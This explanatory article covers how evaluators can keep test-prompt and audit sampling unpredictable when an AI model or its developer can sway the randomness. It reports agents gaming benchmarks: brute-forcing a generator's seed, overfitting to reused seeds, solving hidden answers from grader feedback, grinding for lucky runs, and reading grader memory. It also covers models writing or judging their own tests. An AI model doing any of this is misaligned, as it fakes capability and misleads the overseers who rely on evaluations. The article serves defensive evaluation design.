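# Drawing unpredictable test prompts and audit samples when the evaluated model can influence the randomness

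## How a model can influence a random draw, and what that influence costs

Evaluators usually test an AI model by sampling, because nobody can read every answer it might give. A company's safety team, a government institute or an outside auditor draws some test prompts from a large collection, or some records from a log of the model's work, and uses them to infer how the model behaves on the rest. This inference relies on the assumption that the thing being inspected doesn't influence the draw. A shipment of bolts can't influence which bolts are inspected, but an AI model might, because it may run code on the machine that draws the sample or have written part of the sampling code. Its developer also has a financial stake in the result.

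If a model fails on 5% of a very large pool of prompts, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes none of the failing prompts is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. An evaluator who sees no failures in such a sample can therefore be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below 5%.

That confidence depends on nobody knowing the 100 prompts in advance. Suppose the evaluator's list leaks a week early. The sample is still spread evenly over the pool, but the developer can train the model on those prompts, and a model that recognises them can answer them with special care. The test then finds no failures, even though the model still fails on other prompts in the pool. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026), which studies how an auditor can check the claims of an untrusted model owner, avoids this problem by assuming that the parties collect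 the test data after training has ended and that the owner does not modify the model until the audit is over.

A computer makes such a draw in two stages. First, a *source* supplies raw random bits, for instance from hardware timing noise or a lottery result. The evaluator's program then feeds a short string of these bits, the *seed*, to a *pseudorandom generator*, which stretches it into a random-looking sequence long enough to pick every prompt. The generator is deterministic, so the same seed always gives the same prompts. If the generator is cryptographic, nobody can feasibly predict the sequence without the seed.

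### Five kinds of influence

A model, or someone acting in its favour, can interfere with the random draw by predicting the seed, biasing the bits, contributing to the randomness last, having the draw repeated, or influencing what goes into the pool.

Predicting the seed is the crudest of these methods and the most complete, because anyone with the seed can reproduce the whole test. A developer has the seed whenever an evaluator reuses a published one. An agent (a model that runs commands and edits files by itself) may be able to predict the seed without help if it can access the generator's code. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks and identified predictable generators as one of the flaws that let an agent score without the ability being tested. They also cite EdgeBench, another benchmark, whose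 builders found agents overfitting to seeds that the automatic judge used more than once.

A party that biases bits pushes some of the raw bits towards values it prefers, or fixes a few outright, without controlling the rest. Software is the most likely to have this power. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Linux kernel gathers randomness from keyboard interrupts, mouse movement, disk activity and device drivers. Any program on the machine can cause disk activity, and the model may have written that program. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure under time pressure. The company judged that this posed no significant risk with that model, but warned that a misaligned model could influence the system built to measure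 it, and that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

When a program combines shares of randomness from several parties, the last to contribute can influence the result because it knows the other shares. If it can still choose its own share, it can set the outcome. If it has committed to a share beforehand, it can still see what the result would be and refuse to reveal its share. A developer in a joint draw with an auditor may be in this position, and a model may be too if it writes the final entry of a log from which the evaluator computes a seed. Chattopadhyay, Gurumukhani and Ringach (2023), in *On the Existence of Seedless Condensers*, analyse sources of this type, where bad blocks of bits may depend on every earlier block but on no later one. Their example is a blockchain, a shared ledger to which honest and dishonest participants add blocks in turn.

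Without tampering with any bit, a party can influence a draw by *grinding*, which means running the draw many times, or having someone else run it, and keeping the outcome it prefers. Developers are usually the ones able to do this. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes. The leaderboard's undisclosed policy let a few providers publish the best score and withdraw the others. Grinding can also be less visible. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) point out that when the sample depends on a fingerprint of the dataset, whoever holds the dataset can reorder the items or add a dummy one to get a new sample from effectively the same data.

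A model or developer can shape the pool without affecting the draw. A model that writes the records under audit partly determines what they look like, a model that writes test prompts determines what the test covers, and a developer may choose which records go into the pool. A perfectly uniform sample from such a pool can still give the evaluator little information about the behaviour that matters.

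### Min-entropy and the entropy deficit

To quantify the effect of partial control, an evaluator needs a measure of how much randomness is left, and the standard one is *min-entropy*. A source has k bits of min-entropy if no outcome has a probability above 2^(-k). A string of 100 fair coin tosses has 100 bits, and fixing one toss reduces that to 99.

Min-entropy is suitable here because it depends only on the probability of the most likely outcome. For example, a source of 100-bit strings might emit all zeros half of the time and a uniformly random string otherwise. Its Shannon entropy, the more familiar measure of average unpredictability, is about 51 bits, but its min-entropy is only about 1 bit. If the all-zero string selects a harmless set of prompts, the model avoids a real test half of the time.

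The *entropy deficit*, written D, is the length of the string in bits minus its min-entropy. Cryptographers usually call it the entropy deficiency, as in *Multiplicative and Additive Extractors for Low Entropy Samplable Sources Under Reduced Assumptions* (2026). *Query-to-Communication Lifting for BPP* (2017) defines it for a draw from any finite set as the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes minus the min-entropy, so it also applies when the number of possible samples is not a power of two. Looking at only part of a draw cannot increase the deficit, so if an evaluator draws 300 prompts and reviews only the first 200, the deficit of those 200 is no larger than that of the full draw.

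The deficit leads directly to a bound on the model's chance of escape. Let the draw be a string of m bits, and suppose that b of the 2^m possible strings select no failing prompt. A uniform draw hits one of them with probability p = b/2^m. Under a source with min-entropy k, each of those b strings has probability at most 2^(-k), so together they have at most b × 2^(-k). Since k = m - D, that product equals 2^D × b/2^m. Hence:

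**An event with probability p under a uniform draw has probability at most 2^D × p under a source with entropy deficit D.**

Dodis and Yu (2012), in *Overcoming Weak Expectations*, prove the same result in one line for the average of any nonnegative quantity. The evaluator needs to know only D, not which bits the model influenced or what strategy it followed.

When the bits pass through a pseudorandom generator, the evaluator should apply the bound to the seed and let p be the fraction of seeds whose sample misses every failing prompt. With a cryptographic generator and a long seed, that fraction should be practically the same as the probability that a truly random sample misses them all. The bound would be useless if applied to the generator's output. Choosing 100 prompts from a pool of about a million takes some 2,000 bits, so even a perfectly random 256-bit seed would leave a deficit of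 more than 1,700 bits.

The bound limits how likely a rare event can become, but it protects averages much less. Dodis and Yu show that it fails for quantities that can be negative. Their example is a one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length. If the first bit of the key is stuck at 0, the deficit is only one bit, yet an eavesdropper can read the first bit of every message. An evaluator who wants an accurate failure rate has a similar problem. With one bit of influence, a model could confine the draw to the half of all samples that contain the fewest failures. The chance of a sample with no failures would only double, to about 1.2%, but the expected number of failures among 100 prompts would drop from 5 to about 3.3.

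An *extractor* is one of two kinds of function that can improve a flawed source before the evaluator uses it. It turns the source's output into nearly uniform bits. No deterministic function can do this for every flawed source, even when each source is only one bit short of full min-entropy, so general-purpose extractors also take a short random seed. *Key Derivation Without Entropy Waste* (Dodis, Pietrzak and Wichs, 2014) stresses that the source must be independent of this seed. A model breaks that condition if it sees the seed before biasing the source.

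A *condenser* gives a weaker guarantee. Its output still has a deficit, but a smaller one relative to its length than the input had. This is often enough for an evaluator who only needs a bad event to stay unlikely, and it requires less min-entropy from the source. Dodis and colleagues consider a 128-bit key and an attack that succeeds with probability 2^(-64) when the key is uniform. A general extractor needs about 256 bits of min-entropy in the source to preserve that level of security. Their condenser-based construction keeps the probability below 2^(-62.4) with 138 bits. The test must then be made accurate enough to tolerate the remaining deficit. Chattopadhyay and colleagues explain how to do this for randomised algorithms in general: lower the error by a factor of about 2 to the power of the deficit, then use the imperfect bits directly. For a sampling test, lowering the error means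 drawing more prompts.

### Choosing the best of many draws

Grinding is the easiest influence to measure in bits. Suppose a developer can have the draw made g times and keep whichever result it likes. It can keep a given string only if that string comes up at least once in the g tries. Each try produces the string with probability 2^(-m), so the chance that it comes up is at most g × 2^(-m). This bound holds for every string, so the min-entropy of the final draw is at least m - log2(g), and the deficit is at most log2(g) bits.

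The argument holds for any rule of choice, and the tries need not be independent, because adding up the probabilities gives a valid upper limit either way. Statisticians use the same step, called the Bonferroni correction, to adjust for multiple tests. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, note that the correction is valid under any dependence but conservative when the tries resemble one another. Under their illustrative assumptions, 27 related model variants inflate the best score only as much as 5 to 19 independent tries would. That is equivalent to 2.3 to 4.2 bits, compared with 4.8 bits for a plain count of 27.

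Suppose that, in the example of the evaluator with 100 prompts, the model or its developer can pick the best of 1,024 independent draws. The deficit is then at most 10 bits, and the bound is 1,024 × 0.6%, which is more than 100% and so guarantees no protection. The exact chance that at least one of the 1,024 draws misses every failing prompt is 1 - (1 - 0.0059)^1024, or 99.8%. A developer with far fewer tries would still have a good chance of finding such a draw, since one turns up in about every 169 draws on average.

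Karamuk and colleagues give a smaller example, in which an auditor draws 100 of 1,000 items, 50 of which are bad. The chance of missing all the bad ones is 0.45%, slightly below 0.95^100 because no item can be drawn twice. Five hidden attempts raise it to 2.2%. With only ten bad items, five attempts raise it from 35% to 88%. Such attempts take little time. Karamuk and colleagues' software prepares a dataset of 100,000 items for such an audit in 200 milliseconds, so a dishonest holder could prepare 1,024 rival versions in about three and a half minutes.

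Fortunately for the evaluator, the remedy is cheap too. Each extra prompt multiplies the chance of escape by 0.95, which is the same as buying back log2(1/0.95), or about 0.074 bits. Ten bits therefore cost 10/0.074, or just over 135 extra prompts. Rounding up gives a sample of 236, and 1,024 × 0.95^236 is indeed just under 0.6%. The same calculation for other numbers of draws:

| Draws to choose from | Deficit in bits (at most) | Chance of escape with 100 prompts | Prompts that restore the 0.6% bound |
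|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6% | 100 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.9% | 132 |
| 27 | 4.8 | 15% | 165 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 99.8% | 236 |
| about 1 million (2^20) | 20 | practically 100% | 371 |
| about 4.3 billion (2^32) | 32 | practically 100% | 533 |

The required sample grows with the logarithm of the number of tries, so a developer who makes a thousand times as many attempts forces the evaluator to add only about 135 prompts. The proportional increase barely changes for rarer failures. If the model fails on 1% of the pool, the evaluator needs 511 prompts for the 0.6% bound without grinding and about 1,200 against the best of 1,024 draws, a little under two and a half times as many.

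### What the calculation assumes

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows the deficit, or at least an upper limit on it. The evaluator can't work this out from the draw itself, because no statistical test on 236 prompts can reliably show whether a developer picked the sample from 1,024 candidates. The evaluator has to get the limit from the procedure, based on how many redraws the rules allow and which bits an outsider could have influenced.

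If nobody can establish how many draws the developer tried, the evaluator can instead calculate how much hidden selection a result would withstand, as Yang and Chen do for leaderboards. A clean sample of 400 prompts keeps the chance of escape under 0.6% for up to about 4.8 million draws. An evaluator who doesn't know how many draws the developer tried may still have good reason to think it was fewer than that.

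The deficit must also stay constant as the sample grows. With grinding it does, because choosing the best of 1,024 draws creates a 10-bit deficit however long the draws are. But if the model can slightly bias every bit of the source, the deficit grows with the length of the draw. Drawing a prompt from a pool of a million uses about 20 bits, and once the model's influence over those 20 bits creates a deficit of 0.074 bits, adding prompts no longer improves the bound.

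The calculation also assumes that the pool is fixed before the draw. If the developer can swap items after seeing the selection, the set of escaping samples can change and p no longer applies. The usual safeguard is a *commitment*, a published cryptographic value that fixes data without revealing it. In the scheme of Karamuk and colleagues, the data holder combines each item's hash (a short digital fingerprint) with a secret random value, hashes the result and publishes it. When the draw selects an item, the holder must reveal the item and its secret value, and anyone can check that they reproduce the published hash. The selection comes from a public source of randomness that nobody could predict when the holder made the commitment. The model must also stay fixed, since retraining it after the draw would change which prompts it fails.

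A commitment prevents only those changes to the pool that would come after it. Karamuk and colleagues state that their guarantees concern the committed set, and that other procedures must establish whether it is the right population. Suppose the model or its developer has already filled the pool with easy cases, so that its failure rate is 1% instead of 5%. A uniform draw of 100 prompts, even with an entropy deficit of zero, then has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of missing every failure.

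## Agents that searched for the seed of a test generator

Two audits published in 2026 describe agents that tried to find a test generator's seed by trial and error. One search succeeded and led to a perfect score, while the others failed.

Shao and colleagues describe the successful search. The task, from a set of machine-learning research problems called MLS-Bench, asked the agent to write a policy for a *bandit* problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. The program learns only the reward of the arm it picked, so it has to balance trying new arms against using the best one so far. In this version, it also received some numbers, called the context, before each choice. The harness (the software that runs and scores submissions) generated the environment deterministically from a seed set by a visible command-line parameter.

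One agent assumed that the seed was 42, a number programmers often use. Another wrote code that tried about 200,000 candidate seeds. For each one, the code ran the generator and checked whether the first context was within 10^(-12) of the one the harness had supplied. Even if the context were a single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a search of 200,000 wrong seeds would produce a false match only about once in 2.5 million searches. With the right seed, the code could compute the hidden parameters behind the rewards and pick the best arm every time. It scored 1.0 on this task, compared with about 0.4 for a genuine policy.

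The submitted code opened no private file and looked like a competent bandit algorithm. Shao and colleagues present the case as a constructed probe and say they do not use it to estimate prevalence. Their ordinary audit suggests that such cases are rare. It found no misleading score in 139 MLS-Bench runs, and only 7 of the 352 misleading runs they classified by cause involved a predictable generator. But they rank predictable generators as the hardest flaw to detect, so the audit may have missed some cases.

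The failed searches happened without any such prompting. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models eight times on each of 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, for 2,912 trials in total. Agents have 4 to 18 hours per task and can test their work on the cases provided, but their score depends on hidden cases. A separate verifier with no network connection holds the hidden inputs, the seeds and the correct answers. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, twice tried to reconstruct hidden answers by searching possible values of the private seeds, and failed both times.

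To find such behaviour, Cole and colleagues had language models read every trial, then checked each counted finding by hand against the agent's commands, the instructions and the grader. They counted an exploit attempt only if the commands showed the agent pursuing the score without doing the engineering work. An agent's stated reasoning could support a finding but was never necessary, since models reveal very different amounts of it. The researchers counted failed and reverted attempts, but excluded eleven borderline cases and the trials during construction in which they had told agents to cheat.

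By this definition, 38 of the 2,912 trials (1.3%) contained an attempt. Eight of them earned points, which the researchers set to zero, and none of the eight involved a seed. The hand checks can catch false accusations but not attempts that the reviewing models missed. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that finding no attempts by a model does not prove it made none.

### How long a seed must be

The bandit agent could find the seed by searching because it could run the same generator, it had a context to test each candidate against, and the right seed was among the first 200,000 it tried. That many candidates amount to about 17.6 bits (2^17.6 ≈ 200,000).

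How many seeds an agent can search depends on how long each check takes. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) measured this for image generators, which turn random noise determined by a seed into a picture. The picture retains a trace of the noise, so the researchers could generate the noise for each candidate seed and see which fitted best. With 100,000 candidates, a simple program found the right seed for all 1,000 test images, in about 85 seconds each. For 32-bit seeds, which have 4.3 billion possible values, their tool took about 140 minutes per image and could recover about 95% of the seeds behind pictures from a public sharing site. An agent may therefore be able to recover a test generator's seed from a test item, without seeing the generator's raw numbers.

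If the 140 minutes cover the whole 32-bit range, the tool checked about half a million seeds a second. At that speed, a single machine would need these times to try every seed:

| Seed length | Possible seeds | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 17.6 bits | 200,000 | 0.4 seconds |
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 140 minutes |
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | 17 years |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1.1 million years |
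| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2 × 10^25 years |

In 18 hours, the longest limit in OWE-Bench, the machine could try about 33 billion seeds, enough to cover about 35 bits. Using a thousand machines would add only 10 bits. A 64-bit seed would thus be safe from an agent confined to one computer, but a developer with a million machines could try every value in about 14 months. A 128-bit seed is out of reach for both, since even a billion machines, each a thousand times faster, would need about 20 trillion years.

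This is the most natural explanation for the different outcomes, but Cole and colleagues do not report the length of the seeds that Sol tried to find in their account of the audit. Sol may also have had nothing to check its candidate seeds against. If an evaluator draws the seed for the hidden cases independently of the seed for the practice cases, the practice cases contain no information about the hidden seed. An agent could list every possible seed and still not know which one the verifier uses.

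How hard a seed is to guess depends on its min-entropy, not its length. If a seed has k bits of min-entropy, an agent that tries T seeds finds the right one with probability at most T × 2^(-k). A 64-bit seed set to the time in seconds when a test began has only 86,400 possible values for anyone who knows the date, or about 16.4 bits.

Software can also shorten a seed without the evaluator noticing. Mächtle and colleagues found that the default CPU generator in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, keeps only the lowest 32 bits of a seed, so two 64-bit seeds that share those bits produce identical sequences. The reference code for the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 used an even smaller range of only 100,000 seeds.

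### Why a long seed does not rescue a weak generator

A long seed is useful only if nobody can predict the generator's later outputs from its earlier ones. PyTorch's default CPU generator is the Mersenne Twister, which its designers intended for simulations, where numbers must look random but nobody is trying to predict them. Its state is 624 words of 32 bits, and each output is one of these words after a reversible scrambling. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that 624 consecutive outputs are therefore enough to reconstruct the whole state. Anyone who has them can then compute every later output, however long and random the seed was.

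An evaluator who uses the generator to pick prompts reveals only part of each output, which delays reconstruction of the generator's state but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the pool has 2^20 prompts, about a million, and each pick uses 20 bits of one output. Every output bit is the sum of a fixed set of state bits, in binary arithmetic without carrying. Each pick therefore gives 20 linear equations, and since the state has 19,937 unknown bits that matter, about 1,000 picks determine it. A model that can run code, knows the order of the pool and has seen the first 1,000 prompts of a long test could compute the rest. A cryptographic generator resists this kind of reconstruction, even after millions of outputs.

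Researchers have also trained neural networks to predict the next outputs of weak generators from earlier outputs alone. The simplest target is the linear congruential generator, which multiplies the previous number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after division by a third number, the modulus. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) showed that transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, can continue such sequences with constants that were not in their training data, for moduli up to 2^32. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) extended this to permuted congruential generators, which scramble each number before outputting it. Given 128 outputs, the networks predicted the next one almost perfectly.

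These results are less alarming for evaluators than they may sound. The permuted generators had 16-bit states, so a computer could try all 65,536 possible values in a fraction of a second. The researchers also trained the networks specifically for this purpose, so the results are little evidence of what a general-purpose model could predict without running code. An agent that can run code has better options. For the Mersenne Twister, *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) concluded that a neural network is no faster than the known algebra. The main novelty is that a single network can learn several generators, whereas each classical method targets one.

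Frequent reseeding doesn't necessarily make a weak algorithm unpredictable either. In *One (Thread) Can Keep a (PRNG) Secret, but not Two*, Porat, Klein and Pinkas (2026) studied a generator in Apple's operating systems that took new parameters from a strong source at least every three minutes. They could still narrow its next output to four values until Apple fixed the flaw.

### Submitted code in the grader's process

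Even a cryptographic generator doesn't protect a test if the submitted code can interfere with it. Some coding benchmarks load the agent's program into the same process as the grader, which makes its functions easy to call and time. Code can generally read all the memory in its process, so the program may be able to read the generator's state, reset it to a known value or replace the function that supplies random numbers. If the grader creates its test inputs after loading the submission, the submission can make them predictable. You et al. make the same point about the random numbers language models use to choose their words: an attacker who can replace the call to a generator controls the result, however strong the algorithm is.

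Submissions have already benefited from this lack of separation. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a benchmark in which models write fast code for graphics processors, describes submissions that did nothing and still passed. The grader read their answers from memory that it also used for the reference program, so it found the correct result there. The update's list of common exploits does not include resetting a random generator, but a shared process makes both exploits possible.

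Blocking the known tricks one by one, for instance by rejecting any submission that resets the generator, may not work. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor that looks for ways to score without solving tasks, and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Poor isolation between agent and grader was a main flaw in four of them. A coding agent then patched the flaws, and almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when the auditor searched again, it found that only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Patches were especially easy to bypass where the agent and the grader shared a process. Wang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks need a different design.

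### Seeds reused across rounds

If the grader uses the same seed every time, an agent can exploit it without learning what it is. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of 134 day-long tasks from ByteDance's Seed team, lets agents submit repeatedly and see their scores. One task was to write a controller for a simulated two-legged walker. During development, the judge tested every submission on a single episode with a fixed seed. One agent's controller earned 301.5 points on that episode but averaged only about 12 over 100 episodes that the agent ran locally. A 256-bit seed would not have prevented this, because the agent could keep adjusting the controller to the same episode.

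Detailed feedback makes the problem worse. In an EdgeBench task on predicting fluid flow, the judge reported the error for each hidden case. An agent treated these errors as equations and worked out the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions. It then submitted a table of the answers and scored 1.000, while the best submission based on physics scored 0.165. The developers say they found these problems during construction and stress tests, and they revised or excluded the affected tasks.

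Using a new seed for every submission prevents overfitting to one episode, but if the best score counts, it allows grinding, in which the agent resubmits until it gets a lucky seed. In another EdgeBench task, an agent playing the computer game NetHack removed a fixed seed after recognising that more variable results improved its chance of a lucky evaluation. Its mean score over 311 submissions was 484, but its best was 1,501. Choosing the best of 311 results gives the agent up to 8.3 bits of influence over the outcome.

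### Repairs

Shao and colleagues recommend drawing seeds from a cryptographic source that the agent can't enumerate. The evaluator can seed a cryptographic generator with 128 or 256 random bits from the operating system, but must also check that no library shortens the seed or passes it to a weaker generator.

The evaluator should draw the seed only after the agent has submitted its work. OWE-Bench freezes the declared files at submission and grades only those, so if the seed is drawn after that point, nothing the agent did earlier can depend on it. But drawing the seed late isn't enough if there are too few possible seeds. In the bandit case, the submission included the seed-matching code, which could have searched again during grading and found any new seed among the same 200,000 candidates.

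Evaluators often fix seeds, for example to let others reproduce a result or to give two agents the same cases. They can still do both if they collect all submissions first, draw one seed for all of them, and publish it after grading. A benchmark that gives feedback along the way can use separate seeds for the feedback and the final score. For tasks with random outcomes, EdgeBench now evaluates submissions over a hidden set of seeds. It has also limited the number of submissions and reduced feedback that could reveal hidden answers. Its developers acknowledge that these controls don't stop every adaptive attack. If the final test counted only one chosen submission and used seeds the agent had received no feedback about, overfitting to the earlier seeds would give no advantage.

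The generator must also run where the submission can't reach it. EdgeBench copies the agent's code into a temporary container, an isolated software environment that runs the hidden tests and returns only the permitted feedback. The container is then deleted. This keeps the tests away from the agent while it works, but during grading the agent's code still runs in the same container as the tests. The grader should therefore start the submission as a separate process with restricted permissions, send it the test inputs and read back only its answers. If the submission then resets its own random generator, the grader's is not affected.

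Even an unpredictable seed doesn't help if a test's answers can be guessed for other reasons. In another of Shao and colleagues' constructed probes, the task was to work out which variables in a dataset cause which others, and the generator always listed causes before their effects. An agent that relied on this order raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639. A less predictable seed would have changed the data but not the order, so the fix is to shuffle the variables.

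KernelBench had a related weakness. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, re-examined the benchmark, it removed 43 tasks. One of its criteria for removal was that results barely changed from one random seed to another. If the correct answer is nearly the same for every seed, a program can pass by always returning that answer instead of computing it. Evaluators can find such tasks before release by running the reference solution with several seeds and checking whether its answers differ by more than the grader's margin of error.

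## Test prompts written by a language model

A seeded generator suits tests that a program can produce, such as bandit problems or simulated walkers. To measure how often a model flatters users or resists shutdown, evaluators need realistic conversations, and many now have another language model write them. These tests may have no seed that the tested model could search for. Whether it can predict them depends on how much the writing model's choices vary and on who else can foresee those choices.

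### How Bloom turns a description into tests

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic that builds such tests in four stages. The researcher first writes a configuration file with a description of the behaviour, any example transcripts, and settings such as conversation length and the model to use at each stage. The developers call this file a "seed", but it's a set of instructions, not a random string.

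In the first stage, a language model reads the file and describes in detail what the test should measure. In the second, it invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user, standing instructions for the tested model and an example of how the behaviour might appear. In the third, a model plays the user and any software tools, and writes each message in response to the tested model's last answer. Finally, a judge model scores every transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

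The researcher fixes the behaviour, the format and the number of tests, while a language model chooses almost everything the tested model reads. Two runs with the same file can produce different scenarios, and the same scenario can develop differently because the messages depend on the tested model's answers. For single-turn tests, the researcher can fix the exact prompts instead.

Gupta and colleagues report that the main result generally varies little when they repeat a whole set of tests. They want this from a reliable measure, but it would also happen if the model writing the tests kept producing the same kinds of scenario. The number of tests can overstate their variety. With the diversity setting at 0.2, a set of 50 tests consists of ten distinct scenarios and four small variations on each. If the evaluated model fails on 5% of scenarios, and the variations of a scenario all pass or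 fail together, the set has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of missing every failure. With 50 distinct scenarios, the chance would be 7.7%.

Anthropic has since integrated Bloom with Petri, its tool for more exploratory tests, and handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. In the current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the researcher chooses separate models to write the scenarios, play the user and judge the result. The tool saves the scenarios as text files, which the researcher can edit, delete, add to or reuse in later runs. Reusing them makes results easier to reproduce, but a developer who has seen the files can prepare for them, as with a reused seed. The manual doesn't describe any step that uses outside random bits to choose the topics or settings.

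### When the writer is related to the tested model

Suppose an evaluator has one Claude model write 100 scenarios to test a newer one. The developer can give the older model the same description thousands of times, see which scenarios it writes most often, and train the newer model on those. The scenarios would still look random to the evaluator, who can't foresee them. If the two models had similar training, the newer one may also tend to generate the same scenarios without any preparation.

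This similarity can weaken a test even if neither model is trying to influence it. The related model may do badly in situations that the writer rarely generates, and the test would seldom include them. A writer trying to help the related model pass could also choose harmless scenarios, or include phrases that the related model would recognise as signs of a test. Gupta and colleagues did not measure how well a model can predict scenarios written by itself or a related model, so their results can't show how large these risks are.

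Evaluators use related models in this way. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, played the user and judged the results for all 16 models tested in Bloom's published benchmarks. In a study of whether models favour their own work as judges, Opus 4.1 was both the evaluator and one of the tested models. In an example from Meridian Labs' manual, Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user in tests of six models, including itself.

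Claude Opus 4.6 helped debug its own evaluations. Anthropic saw no significant risk in this because it considered its standard training unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and had found no evidence of such goals in the model. The second reason is partly circular, because the lack of evidence may rest partly on evaluations the model helped debug. Anthropic's later practice seems similar. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the company's main alignment test, Anthropic bases 2,300 sessions on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. People therefore choose the starting points, but Claude Mythos Preview served as an investigator and a judge in its own test. Another Anthropic system card has a section titled "Claude's review of this assessment".

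The choice of model to write the prompts can change what a test covers. Gupta and colleagues had several models write political questions for a test of bias. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. The choice of model to play the user can also affect the results. In one experiment, the researchers instructed a model to become increasingly upbeat during a conversation. It scored about six points higher than an ordinary model on a ten-point scale when other models played the user, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 did.

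### How random language models' choices are

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word fragment and drawing one at random. Even if the draw is fair, an option with a probability of 99% will be chosen nearly every time.

*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) measures how well models can draw from a given probability distribution. Its 448 tasks include sampling from named distributions, predicting the output of programs that use random numbers, and shuffling short lists. For each task, the benchmark queries a model 100 times separately and compares its answers with 10,000 draws from the correct distribution, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The main measure, KS@100, is the share of tasks on which a model's 100 answers pass this test.

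The test is lenient. With these sample sizes and the researchers' threshold, a model fails only if the gap exceeds about 22 percentage points. An ordinary pseudorandom generator passed every task, but no language model passed 40%:

| Model | Pass rate with 2 answers | Pass rate with 100 answers | Pass rate on shuffling, 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 94.9% | 32.6% | 21.1% |
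| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.8% | 21.7% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 87.0% | 17.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.8% | 4.7% | 0% |

The difference between the first two columns shows why an evaluator can't judge randomness from a few outputs. Almost any single answer is plausible, and the bias becomes visible only over many answers. Shuffling is the task most like drawing a sample, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed it every time, even though the lists had at most five items and the score depended only on which item came first.

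More reasoning helped little, raising the pass rate on text and code tasks by at most 3.5 percentage points in the four models tested with and without it. Raising the temperature, which makes the draw more varied, brought the best model's pass rate on those tasks to 39.6%.

These scores measure how well the answers fit a distribution, not how hard they are to guess. For example, a model that draws evenly from the wrong range fails the test but is still hard to predict. Abaskohi and colleagues tested models available in the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

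In an experiment from early 2026, described in *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Smith asked five Claude models for a random first name 37,500 times, with various prompts. Of 18,503 answers to requests for a male name, 4,367 were "Marcus". With the simplest prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" 100 times out of 100. When a prompt sought more variety by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to imagine a uniform distribution over all names in history, its answers became less varied overall, and nearly half of the female names were "Amara".

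A model that writes many scenarios in a single response can avoid repeating itself, so a Bloom set is probably more varied than the answers to 100 separate requests for a name. But the model could still write similar sets each time.

### Estimating min-entropy from repeated outputs

An evaluator can estimate the min-entropy of a writer's choices from p alone, where p is the most common choice's share of the outputs. The estimate is -log2(p) bits. "Marcus" made up 23.6% of the male names, which gives 2.1 bits. Across all 37,500 answers, Smith calculated a Shannon entropy of 7.1 bits, but the same data give a min-entropy of only 3.1 bits. Even that is too high if someone knows which model and prompt the evaluator used. For Opus 4.5 with the simplest prompt, the min-entropy estimate is zero.

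Suppose an evaluator gives a writer a list of 64 topics and asks it 200 times, in separate conversations, to pick one at random. A uniform choice would have 6 bits of min-entropy. If the most common topic comes up 30 times, its share is 15%, and the estimated min-entropy is 2.7 bits. The true share could be higher, so the evaluator should add a margin for sampling error. The standard error is the square root of 0.15 × 0.85 / 200, or about 2.5 percentage points. Adding 2.33 standard errors gives an upper limit of about 21% with 99% confidence, and therefore a min-entropy of at least 2.3 bits.

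The entropy deficit is then up to 3.7 bits per prompt, far above the 0.074 bits at which adding prompts stops improving the bound. The bound describes a worst case that can happen. If the language model never writes prompts on the topics where the tested model fails, a longer test will not find those failures.

The method also needs many outputs to confirm a high min-entropy. Even if all 200 outputs were different, the evaluator could be 99% confident only that the min-entropy was at least about 5 bits. Confirming 20 bits would take at least 7 million outputs.

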